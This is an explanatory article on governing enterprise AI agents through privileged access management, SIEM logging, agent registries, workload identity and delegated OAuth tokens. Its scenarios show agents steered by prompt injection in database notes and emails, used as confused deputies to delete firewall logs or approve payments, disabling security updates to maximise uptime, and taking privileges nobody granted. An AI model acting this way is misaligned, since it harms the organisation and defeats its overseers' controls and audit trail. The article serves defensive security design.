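# Privileged access management and SIEM systems as controls over AI agents in enterprise networks

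## What privileged access management and SIEM systems do, and what changes with AI agents

Privileged access management (PAM) systems manage powerful accounts, such as those that can reconfigure a server, read a payroll database or create other accounts. They store the passwords and keys to these accounts, control who may use them and for how long, and record what people do with them. Security information and event management (SIEM) systems collect logs from many machines, match related entries and raise alerts about activity that looks wrong. Many large organisations run both. They set up these systems mainly with human administrators in mind, and are now extending them to AI agents, software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human supervision.

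### Identity, authorisation and privilege

Before a computer system opens a file or restarts a service for someone, it has to establish who is asking and whether they are allowed to do so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the usual terms in the *Glossary* published with its digital identity guidelines. A digital identity is an attribute, or a set of attributes, that uniquely describes a subject in a given context, such as a staff number within a company. Authentication means proving a claim to an identity by showing control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a phone app that generates codes. Authorisation is the decision to grant access, typically made by automatically checking the subject's attributes. A payroll clerk can pass authentication and still not be authorised to restart the payroll server.

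Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes a service account as one typically used by an application or computing workload rather than a person. A program that prints invoices at night, for example, logs in through a service account and can then reach everything that account can reach. Security teams call such accounts and credentials non-human identities. The standards treat them inconsistently. One NIST definition of authorisation covers users, programs and processes, but the digital identity guidelines use "subject" to mean a natural person, according to their glossary.

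Privileged access is access that can change systems, security settings or sensitive data beyond what an ordinary user can do. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged Users Security Policy* sorts it into tiers by the damage that a compromised account could do. The tiers range from accounts that would give an attacker control of the entire organisation to those used for jobs like first-line support and password resets. Privileged access management (PAM) adds to the ordinary rules for accounts. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Introduction to identity and access management* describes it as additional processes and controls for the most sensitive operations in a system.

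### One session by a human administrator

Suppose a company's billing report fails overnight, and fixing it requires reading one database to find the fault and restarting one service. An administrator can do both from a privileged account that she and several colleagues share on the billing server. In the draft NIST guide *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) describe three PAM systems they built in a laboratory from commercial products. In this example, her session follows the first system, with an approval step added from the guide's general design.

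She logs in to the PAM system instead of the billing server, using her username, her password and a one-time code from her phone. The PAM system checks the username and password against the company directory and has a separate server verify the code. She then requests a session on the billing server. Depending on company policy, the system may grant a routine request at once or hold it until a colleague approves it. Policy also limits the session's length, to four hours in one of the guide's examples.

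Once the request goes through, the PAM system retrieves the account's current password from its vault, a secure password store. Administrators call this step credential checkout. Some products then display the password for the administrator to type in, but in the NIST build she never sees it. A program called an application launcher logs in for her, relays the session and can record it for later replay. She reads the database, finds the fault, restarts the service and closes the session, which returns the account to the vault. The PAM system then changes the password so that any copy stolen during the session no longer works.

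One of the other two laboratory systems had no shared account and instead raised the privileges of the administrator's own account for a fixed period. The other kept the shared account but didn't change the password between sessions, which is simpler but gives anyone who steals the password longer to use it.

Meanwhile the SIEM receives entries from several machines. With invented times and names, they might look like this:

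| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Authentication server | Accepts the administrator's one-time code |
| 09:03 | PAM system | Receives her request for a session on the billing server |
| 09:06 | PAM system | Registers a colleague's approval, with a four-hour limit |
| 09:07 | PAM system | Takes the password for "billing-admin" from the vault and starts recording |
| 09:07 | Billing server | Admits "billing-admin" from the PAM system's address |
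| 09:19 | Billing server | Restarts the report service for "billing-admin" |
| 09:24 | PAM system | Closes the session and changes the password |

The billing server's own entries show only the name "billing-admin". The PAM entries link that name to one person, and the SIEM shows both sets of entries together. Without a PAM system, as Waltermire and colleagues point out, an investigator has to search through logs and interview the administrators to learn who made a change. The SIEM can also raise an alert if "billing-admin" logs in while the PAM system has no open session for it, since somebody has probably obtained the password another way.

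A SIEM takes a lot of preparation. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, tells practitioners in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) to reconcile clocks across time zones and field names across products ("src_ip" in one log may be "sourceAddress" in another). They also have to check that the right machines are sending logs. If two of a company's twelve directory servers send none, the SIEM has a blind spot there. The SIEM analyses the logs using fixed rules and a baseline of normal activity. If it is badly tuned, it either misses real incidents or produces so many false alarms that analysts stop looking closely.

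The administrator's morning included all four things these systems do with permissions: granting, tracking, revoking and validating them. The systems granted her access when policy and a colleague allowed her request, and tracked it through the recording and the logs. The Australian government's controls, which Microsoft lists beside the products it offers for meeting them, require central logging of privileged access events at the two higher of three maturity levels. The systems revoked her access when the session closed and the password changed. Revocation can also be slower, as when the UK Cabinet Office has line managers arrange the removal of privileged access that staff no longer need.

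Validation, which is easier to overlook, means checking at login that the administrator is who she claims to be and that policy allows her request. Over months, it also means checking whether she still needs the access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Restrict administrative privileges* requires organisations at the two higher maturity levels to disable privileged access after 12 months unless someone revalidates it, and after 45 days without use.

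### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Other software gives the model a goal, a description of the available tools and the data the task involves. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The software carries out that request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Each request to another system, such as a database query or a service restart, is a tool call.

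The fullest official account of the security problems is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 paper that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies note that an agent takes measurable goals from a user's directions, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task.

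Instructions and data reach the model as text in the same input, and nothing in that text reliably marks which is which. An attacker who can get text into an agent's input can exploit this, without a password, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This is called prompt injection. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose wording gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A web page that an agent finds in a search can have the same effect.

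### The same repair, with an agent in the administrator's place

Now suppose an engineer at the company asks an agent to repair the failing billing report. As before, the job requires reading one database and restarting one service. Suppose also that the company runs 200 agents, that each does 40 tasks a day, and that a task takes 12 minutes and 30 tool calls. (These figures are invented.) Each agent then works eight hours a day and makes a call every 24 seconds on average. Together, the agents carry out 8,000 tasks and 240,000 tool calls a day, which is more than eight calls a second if they all work the same hours.

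Practices that suit human sessions fail at this volume. A colleague can consider an administrator's requests because she makes only a few a day, but nobody can consider 8,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can work faster than humans can monitor them. Speed and volume are not new, however. The nightly invoice program makes thousands of calls through its service account, and Waltermire and colleagues already counted applications among the users of a PAM system in 2018.

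The invoice program makes only the calls its programmers wrote into its code, so an administrator can read the code and grant the access it uses. Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* contrasts traditional software, which executes deterministic instructions, with agents, which use a language model to plan a sequence of actions and carry it out at machine speed. The billing agent chooses its calls as it runs, so an administrator cannot list them in advance. Given the same request, it may go straight to the database in one run and begin by searching the server for configuration files in another.

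The six agencies attribute such variation to randomness in the model and to differences in its context and surroundings. They also describe how a goal can have effects its designers never intended, as when an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at NIST, write in the post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) that even under strict limits, an agent may exploit a vulnerability or find credentials that someone left behind, and so gain privileges that nobody gave it. They give no figures for how often this happens.

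The data the agent reads are also a hazard. Suppose the billing database has a free-text field for customers' notes, and one note reads like an instruction to export the customer table. The administrator would find it odd and ignore it. The agent receives the note as part of the same input as the engineer's request, so the note may steer its next tool call. If the agent has a tool that can send data out, the export could still pass every check from the human session, because the account is the right one, the credential is valid and the agent has permission to read that database.

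Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their own personal and company credentials, and agents on a laptop often run under the user's account. The SIEM then receives entries that name the engineer for actions the engineer neither took nor saw. These entries lack the reliable link between account and person that the PAM records had supplied for "billing-admin".

Giving the agent itself a powerful account creates a different problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the files on company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The scenario is especially damaging for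 a SIEM, which relies on those logs as evidence and has them only if it received copies before the agent deleted them.

### How far the existing controls carry over

In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked the public, among other things, what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether the data that identify it should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Galluzzo (2026) reported in a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

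Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those responses for their August post, which argues that companies' problems with agents (shared credentials, keys that never expire, access far broader than the task requires) are ones identity management has faced for decades, and that the solution should build on existing standards. They say each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and be linked to the person or system that operates it. They accept that the standards have to evolve and that agents also raise new problems, but they criticize companies that skip the known remedies in the rush to deploy.

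One reader commenting on the NIST post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that authorisation happens at one moment, after which an agent can switch tools, use a different data source or pass work to another agent. Every permission may be valid even as the work departs from what anyone intended. Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a response to the NIST consultation, similarly argues that an agent can authenticate flawlessly, stay within its delegated authority, log everything and still cause catastrophic harm.

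The critics' description of permissions is hard to dispute. A billing agent that is allowed to restart a service could do so in the middle of a payment run, but so could a human administrator with the same permission. PAM has always relied on the administrator's training, her wish to keep her job and her knowledge that she was being recorded to guide her judgement. A company cannot count on any of these to restrain an agent, so the critics are right that something has to take their place.

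Permissions still limit the worst damage an agent can do. SpruceID, an identity software company with an obvious interest in this conclusion, argued to NIST that a well-made boundary on an agent's capabilities limits what a successful prompt injection can do. If the billing agent can access only one database and one service, a hostile note in an invoice doesn't give it permission to change the payroll. In the patching scenario, if the agent had been permitted to install patches but not to delete logs, the insider's request would have failed at the log deletion, however the model interpreted it.

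The six agencies favour an approach close to NIST's but share much of the critics' caution. They write that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should secure them within their established cyber security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. They also acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. To limit the possible harm, they say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether a simpler solution would work. Until the standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

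Read strictly, this advice rules out the billing report, because the database holds customers' financial records and restarting a live service carries a small risk. It would also rule out most of what PAM governs, since privileged access is largely access to things that are sensitive or easy to break. Yet the same agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend just-in-time credentials, which expire when the task ends, for agents' "high-impact or privileged actions". They seem to expect companies to go further than the advice allows, and to have written much of the guidance for those that do.

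## Finding the agents in use and giving each an identity and an owner

A company needs a list of its agents before it can limit what they access. An employee can connect an agent to company systems in a few minutes without telling the IT department, so the security team usually has to assemble the list from records kept for other purposes.

### Where agents leave traces

Application consents are a good place to begin. When an employee lets an outside application read her work mailbox, she approves a consent screen, and the company's identity provider (the service that handles staff logins) records which application received which permissions. These records can reveal agents that run on a supplier's servers and leave no trace on company machines. They omit agents that use a password or key someone gave them. They can also be misleading, because a supplier may add an agent to a product that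 staff approved years ago, and the old consent may then cover it.

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to access a service. Administrators can list the keys in each service's console, and scanning tools can search code for strings that look like keys. These searches tend to find something because people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, as NIST noted in its August post. But a key doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone with a copy can call the service, so one key may belong to several agents or to none. Keys that an employee obtained through a personal account don't appear in the company's consoles.

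The company's directory lists its service accounts, including any that developers created for agents. But an agent's account looks much like the nightly invoice program's account, and a developer may attach an agent to an existing account.

Endpoint security software records which programs run on company laptops and servers. It can recognise well-known agent products by their file names or their publishers' signatures, but an agent written in-house may appear only as Python, the language of its code. Network logs can help find these agents, because most agents contact a language model many times during a task, and the addresses of the large model providers are well known. But encryption hides the contents of this traffic, so an agent can look like an employee using a chatbot in a browser. An agent whose model runs on the laptop itself produces no such traffic.

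Agents that run on a laptop under the user's own account are the hardest to find. Suppose an engineer installs a coding agent, pays for it herself and lets it use her terminal, where she has already logged in to the company's servers. This creates no consent record, company key or service account. The endpoint software records a program she started, the network logs show traffic to a model provider that many of her colleagues also use, and the servers record her name. NIST acknowledges that local agents make a central registry hard to maintain, and suggests running them in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit what they can access. Giving the container its own account would also make the agent easier to find.

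Agents can register with the services they use and still be anonymous. Many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), criticises MCP's use of a method that lets any client register with a server and obtain credentials. If registration is open to the public, the server accumulates many clients that it cannot link to anyone. The paper also warns that agents that operate a browser or desktop through the screen, as a person would, bypass the access controls on APIs.

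The number of agents that companies overlook is hard to estimate. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the ratio of machine identities to human ones at more than 80 to 1, and as high as 144 to 1. Machine identities include service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows as well as agents, so these ratios don't show how many agents a company has. In their introduction, they also assert, without giving a survey sample, that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access.

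### What to record about each agent

When the security team finds an agent, it needs somewhere to record what the agent is and who answers for it. The contents of such a registry are still open to debate, and NIST asked in its concept paper which details are essential. An entry for the billing-report agent might look like this, again with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-billing-repair |
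| Owner | Billing operations team, with the team's lead as named contact |
| Purpose | Find and repair faults in the overnight billing report |
| Model and version | A hosted language model, fixed at the provider's October 2026 version |
| Tools | Database query; service restart |
| Permitted roles | Read the billing database; restart the report service |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews the entry |

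An agent's owner and its user are often different people. An engineer on the night shift may ask the agent for a repair, while the billing operations team decides whether the agent should exist and is responsible for any damage it causes. Naming both a person and a team as owner helps when the person changes jobs.

The model's version belongs in the entry because a provider's update to the model may change the agent's tool calls, even if nobody at the company has changed the agent's code. Tools and roles need separate lines because a tool determines what the agent can attempt, while a role determines what the other system will allow. If the tool is a general-purpose command line, readers learn very little from the tools line, and the roles matter much more. The expiry date forces the owner to decide periodically whether to keep the agent.

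### Whose account the agent uses

Suppose the billing agent restarts the wrong service and customers can't pay for an hour. The account the agent was using determines what an investigator can learn from the logs.

If the agent was using the engineer's own account, the billing server's log shows the engineer's name, even though she may have been away from her computer. NIST considers this confusion a particular problem where organisations need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny an action, as when they process financial transactions or share health information. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock the engineer out of her work.

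A shared service account at least shows that software was responsible. But if all 200 of the company's agents use it, 240,000 tool calls a day appear under one name. To find which agent made a call, the investigator would have to compare the time of the call with each agent's own records, if it kept any. Disabling the account would also stop every agent in the company.

If each agent has its own identity, an administrator can find "agent-billing-repair" in the log, look up its owner in the registry, and disable it without disabling other agents. Spruce Systems (2026), the company behind SpruceID, told NIST that every agent needs a unique identifier within the environment where it runs. According to NIST's August post, companies and identity suppliers broadly agree. The log would still have to show whom the agent was acting for, which is a matter of delegation.

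Giving each agent one identity may still be too coarse if three engineers are running copies of the billing agent at once. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a November meeting of internet standards groups discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and asks what a service dealing with the subagent needs to know.

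Giving each instance its own identity would let the investigator find the one that made the mistake. But at 8,000 tasks a day, with one instance per task, it would create two million identities in 250 working days, and nobody could review that many registry entries. A workable compromise is to keep one entry per agent and put a run number in the logs and in each task's short-lived credential.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity tied to facts that other systems can verify, such as a digital signature of its current code and model. Systems would check those facts at every critical operation, so an agent with altered code would fail the next check. The model is harder to verify than the code, because a company that uses a hosted model never receives the model's files and has to rely on the provider's statement of which version is running.

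Identifying agents more thoroughly also reduces their users' privacy. Flanagan points out that records of an agent's work can reveal what its user was trying to do. For example, she might have asked for a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Services could combine such records if they all receive the same identifier. A company needs to link the billing agent to an engineer in its own logs, but an outside supplier may need only proof that the agent has permission to place an order.

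### How a program proves its identity

A name in a registry is of little use if any program can claim it. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving running programs, or workloads, names that they can prove cryptographically. SPIRE is software that implements it. NIST lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. For the billing agent, the process works as follows:

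1. An administrator creates an entry on the SPIRE server. It contains the agent's name, made up of the company's domain and a path such as "agents/billing-repair", and the conditions a program must meet to receive that name. These might specify the machine, the operating system account and the fingerprint of the container image (the packaged copy of the program).
2. A SPIRE helper program on the machine proves to the server which machine it is running on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. The server checks the document and gives the helper its own certificate.
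3. The billing agent starts and contacts the helper through a channel that is available only on that machine. It doesn't need a password.
4. The helper finds out from the operating system which process has contacted it, then collects facts such as the process's account and container image.
5. If those facts match the entry, the helper gives the agent a certificate containing its name, along with a private key. The server has signed the certificate, which by default lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it before it expires.
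6. The agent presents the certificate to the database and proves that it holds the private key. The database checks the server's signature and reads the name. A separate authorisation decision determines whether that name may read the table.

Giving an agent a short-lived certificate removes the long-lived secret that someone might otherwise leave in a configuration file. A thief who copies the certificate and key can use them only until the certificate expires.

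SPIRE checks facts about the program and its machine but cannot check what the model is doing. An agent that has read a malicious note in the billing database still meets every condition and keeps its certificate. If one program hosts all 200 agents, they share one operating system process and all receive the same name. The checks are also weaker on a laptop, where the engineer can start any program under her own account. Many home-made agents run through the Python interpreter, so a fingerprint of the running program identifies Python rather than the agent's script.

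### Creating the agent's account in other systems

The billing agent may also need an account with an outside service, such as the company's support ticket service. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard way for one system to manage accounts in another. The company's directory sends the ticket service a structured record, and the service creates an account and returns its own identifier for it. The directory uses that identifier to update the account, for example with a new display name, and eventually to deactivate or delete it. NIST notes that SCIM does not itself authenticate or authorise anyone.

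SCIM's core standard has record types for users and groups, but none for agents. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Zollner, Dingle and Kazzouzi, 2026) proposes one, so that a directory can describe an agent to a service in the same format whatever platform the agent runs on. The service could then authenticate and authorise the agent as an agent. The proposal is an early draft that expires on 7 December 2026 unless it is renewed. An earlier proposal, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), has already expired. Without a common format, suppliers may each develop their own. South warns that developers would then have to build a separate connection for each one, and companies would have to manage several security models with different weaknesses.

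### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft already sells a registry of this kind. Entra Agent ID adds agents to Entra, the directory where many companies keep their staff accounts. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities* describes Entra Agent ID as part of Agent 365, a product for observing and governing agents. Each agent has an account, called an agent identity, with an Entra-generated identifier, a display name and, usually, a sponsor.

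The agent identity has no credentials of its own, so administrators store credentials on a blueprint, a template for creating agent identities. When the agent needs to act, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to request an access token, a temporary digital pass, from Entra. According to Microsoft, permissions that an administrator grants to the blueprint also apply to the agent identities made from it.

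A company could therefore have 200 agent identities that all depend on one set of credentials. Investigators could tell the agents apart in the logs, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could request tokens for any of them. If an administrator gave the blueprint permission to restart services because the billing agent needed it, the other 199 agents would receive it too. Separate blueprints for agents with privileged access would reduce both risks.

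Microsoft's terms can also be confusing, because its "owners" are technical administrators who manage setup and credentials. Its "sponsors" are accountable for an agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it, so they are closer to the owner in the billing agent's registry entry. In the documentation for its China cloud, Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity, but on its general page, Microsoft says only that an identity can have one. Administrators can also assign sponsors after an identity is created, and Microsoft's Foundry platform for building agents creates identities automatically, so a company would be wise to check for identities that have no sponsor.

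Administrators can filter Entra's sign-in logs by type of agent, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and directory data, list agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. Microsoft therefore tells customers to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to identify the agents. An agent that runs on an engineer's laptop and uses the engineer's own login would presumably appear as the engineer in both.

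### Signs that something has gone wrong

Kurtz and Krawiecka divide the identity risks of AI systems into 37 sub-categories. One is "static credential persistence", in which an agent's key or password stays valid long after the task that required it. Another is that an agent's permissions stay fixed while its needs change from task to task. They also treat each handover from an agent to a subagent as a point where accountability can be lost.

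Their examples vary in strength. They identify API keys and the credentials of PAM providers as major targets of Silk Typhoon, a state-sponsored espionage campaign. If a company moves its agents' secrets into a PAM system, an attacker who gets into that system could reach many of them at once. They also attribute the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which they put at $5.4 billion to $10 billion, to a single ungoverned automated agent. But the outage came from a faulty update to security software that crashed Windows computers, and a better record of the software's identity and owner would not have prevented it.

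Comparing the registry with the SIEM's logs can expose many ordinary failures. An identity in the logs but not the registry may belong to an agent nobody registered. If a registered agent produces no log entries, the team may have retired it, or its logs may not be reaching the SIEM. A key used on two unrelated machines suggests that someone has copied it. If an engineer's account makes a call every 24 seconds while she is on holiday, she may be sharing her login with an agent.

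### NIST's project

NIST hopes to show companies how to combine these pieces. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on the concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The proposed project covers agents that companies run themselves, and its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. NIST named SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP among the standards it might use, and asked whether companies should tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide, much as Waltermire and colleagues did for PAM.

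NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo, then published its August post and, on 27 October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" ("super intelligence") where the concept paper used "AI", but the subject is the same. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments through an online resource hub and now reviews feedback continuously. The page gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and does not yet list a practice guide.

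## Delegating a user's authority to an agent

Once the billing agent has its own identity, the billing database can recognise it but must still determine whether to answer its queries. The database could check the agent's permissions or those of the engineer who asked for the repair. If it checks only the agent's, anyone who can give the agent a task can use whatever access the agent has.

### Impersonation, delegation and acting alone

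The usual terms, impersonation and delegation, come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, an internet standard published in 2020. An agent impersonates the engineer if the services it calls cannot distinguish it from her. They treat its requests as hers, even if it has only a few of her rights and only for a minute. Under delegation, the agent uses some of her rights but keeps its own identity, and the services can see that it is acting for her. An agent can also act on its own authority with no user involved, as when a timer starts the billing agent at 03:00 to check that the report has run.

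The OpenID Foundation paper that South edited calls for delegation to replace impersonation, because impersonation leaves gaps in accountability. It also points out that one agent may alternate between working for a user and working independently. Letting the model choose between the two is risky, because an agent that fails to read a table on an engineer's behalf could try again on its own authority. The software around the model should choose instead, based on what started the task.

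### A token exchange for the billing report

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. An authorisation server, often part of the company's identity provider, issues access tokens, and the application presents them to the service. Token exchange is an extension that lets a program trade a token it has for one suited to a particular call.

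Suppose the engineer logs in to the billing agent during the night shift, and her login gives the agent's software a token for her. The software also has a token that proves the agent's own identity. At 02:15 it sends both to the authorisation server, hers as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token", with the address of the billing database and the permission it requests, "read". The software must also authenticate itself. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server skips that check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

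The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token that lasts 900 seconds, enough for a 12-minute task. Without its signature, and with invented values, the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer-417",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-billing-repair" },
  "aud": "https://billing-db.example.com",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp": 1796610600
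}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, whose public key the database uses to check the signature |
| sub | The subject: the engineer, whose authority the agent is using |
| act | The actor: the agent that is using it |
| aud | The audience: the service that should accept the token |
| scope | The operations the token permits |
| exp | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 02:30 UTC on 7 December 2026 |

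The agent needs another token to restart the report service. It could request one token for both jobs, but a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service. Requesting "read" and "restart" for the database and the report service would therefore include an unintended permission to restart the database.

The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. If the server leaves out the "act" field, the agent may receive an impersonation token through the same exchange. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its product supports token exchange even if the product doesn't delegate. A customer can check by decoding a token from a test run and looking for the "act" field.

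The exchange also doesn't make the new token's validity depend on the old one's. If an administrator cancels the engineer's token at 02:20, the agent's token may keep working until 02:30 unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

### Which permissions count

An agent working for a user should be able to use a permission only if the user has it, the agent has it and the task allows it. If U, A and T are the sets of permissions for the user, the agent and the task, the agent's effective permissions are their intersection, U ∩ A ∩ T.

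Suppose the billing agent's owner has recently let it read support tickets as well. For the engineer's request, the sets might be:

- U = {read billing database, restart report service, restart payment service}
- A = {read billing database, restart report service, read support tickets}
- T = {read billing database, restart report service}

The intersection is {read billing database, restart report service}. The agent cannot restart the payment service for her, even though she could do it herself, and it cannot open the tickets.

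Now suppose an analyst makes the same request. She may read the billing database and the support tickets but may not restart anything. The intersection shrinks to {read billing database}, so the agent can find the fault for her, but someone else has to authorise the restart.

If the report service checks the agent's own permissions instead, it accepts the restart, because A contains it. The analyst has then restarted a live service without permission. The service's log shows a registered agent using a permission it has, so nothing in the entry looks wrong.

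Leaving out the task causes a different problem. For the analyst, U ∩ A includes the support tickets, so a hostile note in the billing database could direct the agent to customers' private messages during an unrelated job. Even without an attacker, an agent may use more privilege than a job needs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent used the command line in 40% of runs of a task that required only reading and writing files. The percentage is rough because it comes from ten runs with one model, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded. Deciding what T should contain takes separate work.

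Jones and colleagues leave policies such as the intersection rule to each deployment. An authorisation server can calculate the intersection when it issues a token, but it may have no record that, for example, the engineer can see only European invoices, because such restrictions often exist only in the database. The database therefore has to check both the engineer's permissions and the token's scope.

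Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is too strict for some useful agents. An employee who has forgotten her password has no permission to reset passwords, so a help-desk agent with only her permissions couldn't reset it for her. The agent has to act on its own authority, which the company can keep very narrow. For example, its tool might reset only the password of the person whose identity the help desk has just verified, without accepting an account name from the model.

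### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance describes a patching agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request. This is a simple case of a confused deputy. The insider lacked permission to delete the logs, but the agent had it, and the system checked only the agent's permissions. The intersection rule would block the deletion both because the insider was not permitted to do it and because it is not part of installing a patch.

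The patch would probably fail too, since someone outside the privileged IT group is unlikely to have permission to install software on every device. If the company wants ordinary staff to start patches, it has to let the agent install approved patches on the agent's own authority, without giving it access to the logs. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

Their procurement scenario unfolds more slowly. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. This activity appears in the logs under a trusted agent's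 name, so it looks legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

Delegation would help if the payment system required a token naming an employee who may approve payments, because an attacker who controlled only a minor tool would not have one. But if the finance director were using the agent to approve a batch of invoices, the compromised tool could add a false invoice to the batch, and the director's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task might all allow the payment. An attacker who can influence the agent may therefore still be able to use the user's authority, even though the intersection rule prevents users from gaining the agent's.

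*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and explains why agents are especially prone to the confused deputy problem. Older confused deputies received an explicit request from another program, but the request that misleads an agent may be a sentence in an email, a document or a tool result.

Agents that many people share can cause the same problem without an attacker. Goel describes an agent that assists developers across a company and uses company credentials to access proprietary source code. A developer who cannot open a repository asks the agent about a file in it, and the agent retrieves the file. The software has no flaw, and the developer may not know that the file was off limits. A thief who takes over that developer's account can reach everything the agent can, not only the developer's few repositories.

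Goel proposes replacing the company credentials with tokens limited to what each user may access, or with "on-behalf-of" tokens that delegate the user's authority without exceeding it. The repository would then refuse the developer's request whether it came directly or through the agent. The company would need infrastructure to manage the tokens, narrow permissions could complicate some workflows, and the agent could do less independently than with a long-lived identity of its own. Goel bases the argument for this change on analysis of the design, since the experiment did not include a shared agent.

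### Passing authority to sub-agents

Suppose the billing agent creates a sub-agent to search the database for the fault. The sub-agent doesn't need to restart anything, so it should only have permission to read the billing database. If it creates another sub-agent to examine one table, the new sub-agent should be able to read only that table. Permissions can shrink or stay the same at each handover but should never grow. Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for this narrowing.

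Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which delegation fails. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task is read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts its request. The service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that the payment request came from an email or that the user had asked only for a summary.

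One remedy is for the agent to request a narrower token from the authorisation server at each handover. The token's "act" field can record the chain by naming the sub-agent, with the billing agent's name nested inside. Another remedy is to use a macaroon, a token whose holder can derive a more restricted version by adding conditions such as a task number, a time limit or a maximum number of uses. The conditions help only if the service that finally receives the token can check them.

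The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want delegations to have explicit expiry times and a recorded chain of grants. Surapani and colleagues found that early proposals agree on preserving the chain and narrowing permissions at each step, but call this a "shared design intuition" among a small number of sources, not a settled consensus. There is still no agreed way to describe a task precisely enough for a machine to enforce and clearly enough for the user to understand.

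### Transaction Tokens

Inside a company, one request may pass through several programs. If each program trusts the one before it, a compromised program in the middle can change the request or create a new one. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries the details of the original request from the first program to the last.

In the billing example, the agent presents its access token to a gateway, which exchanges it at the company's transaction token service. The new token contains a unique transaction number, the engineer's identifier, a narrow statement of purpose and the name of the program that requested it. It can also contain details that must not change, such as which service to restart. Each program checks the token's signature, expiry and the network it is valid for, then passes it on unaltered. If a compromised program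 asks the billing server to restart the payment service, the server can compare the request with the token and refuse.

The token service must refuse any request for more scope than the original token had. If it cannot determine the original token's scope, it must reject the request rather than treat the scope as unlimited.

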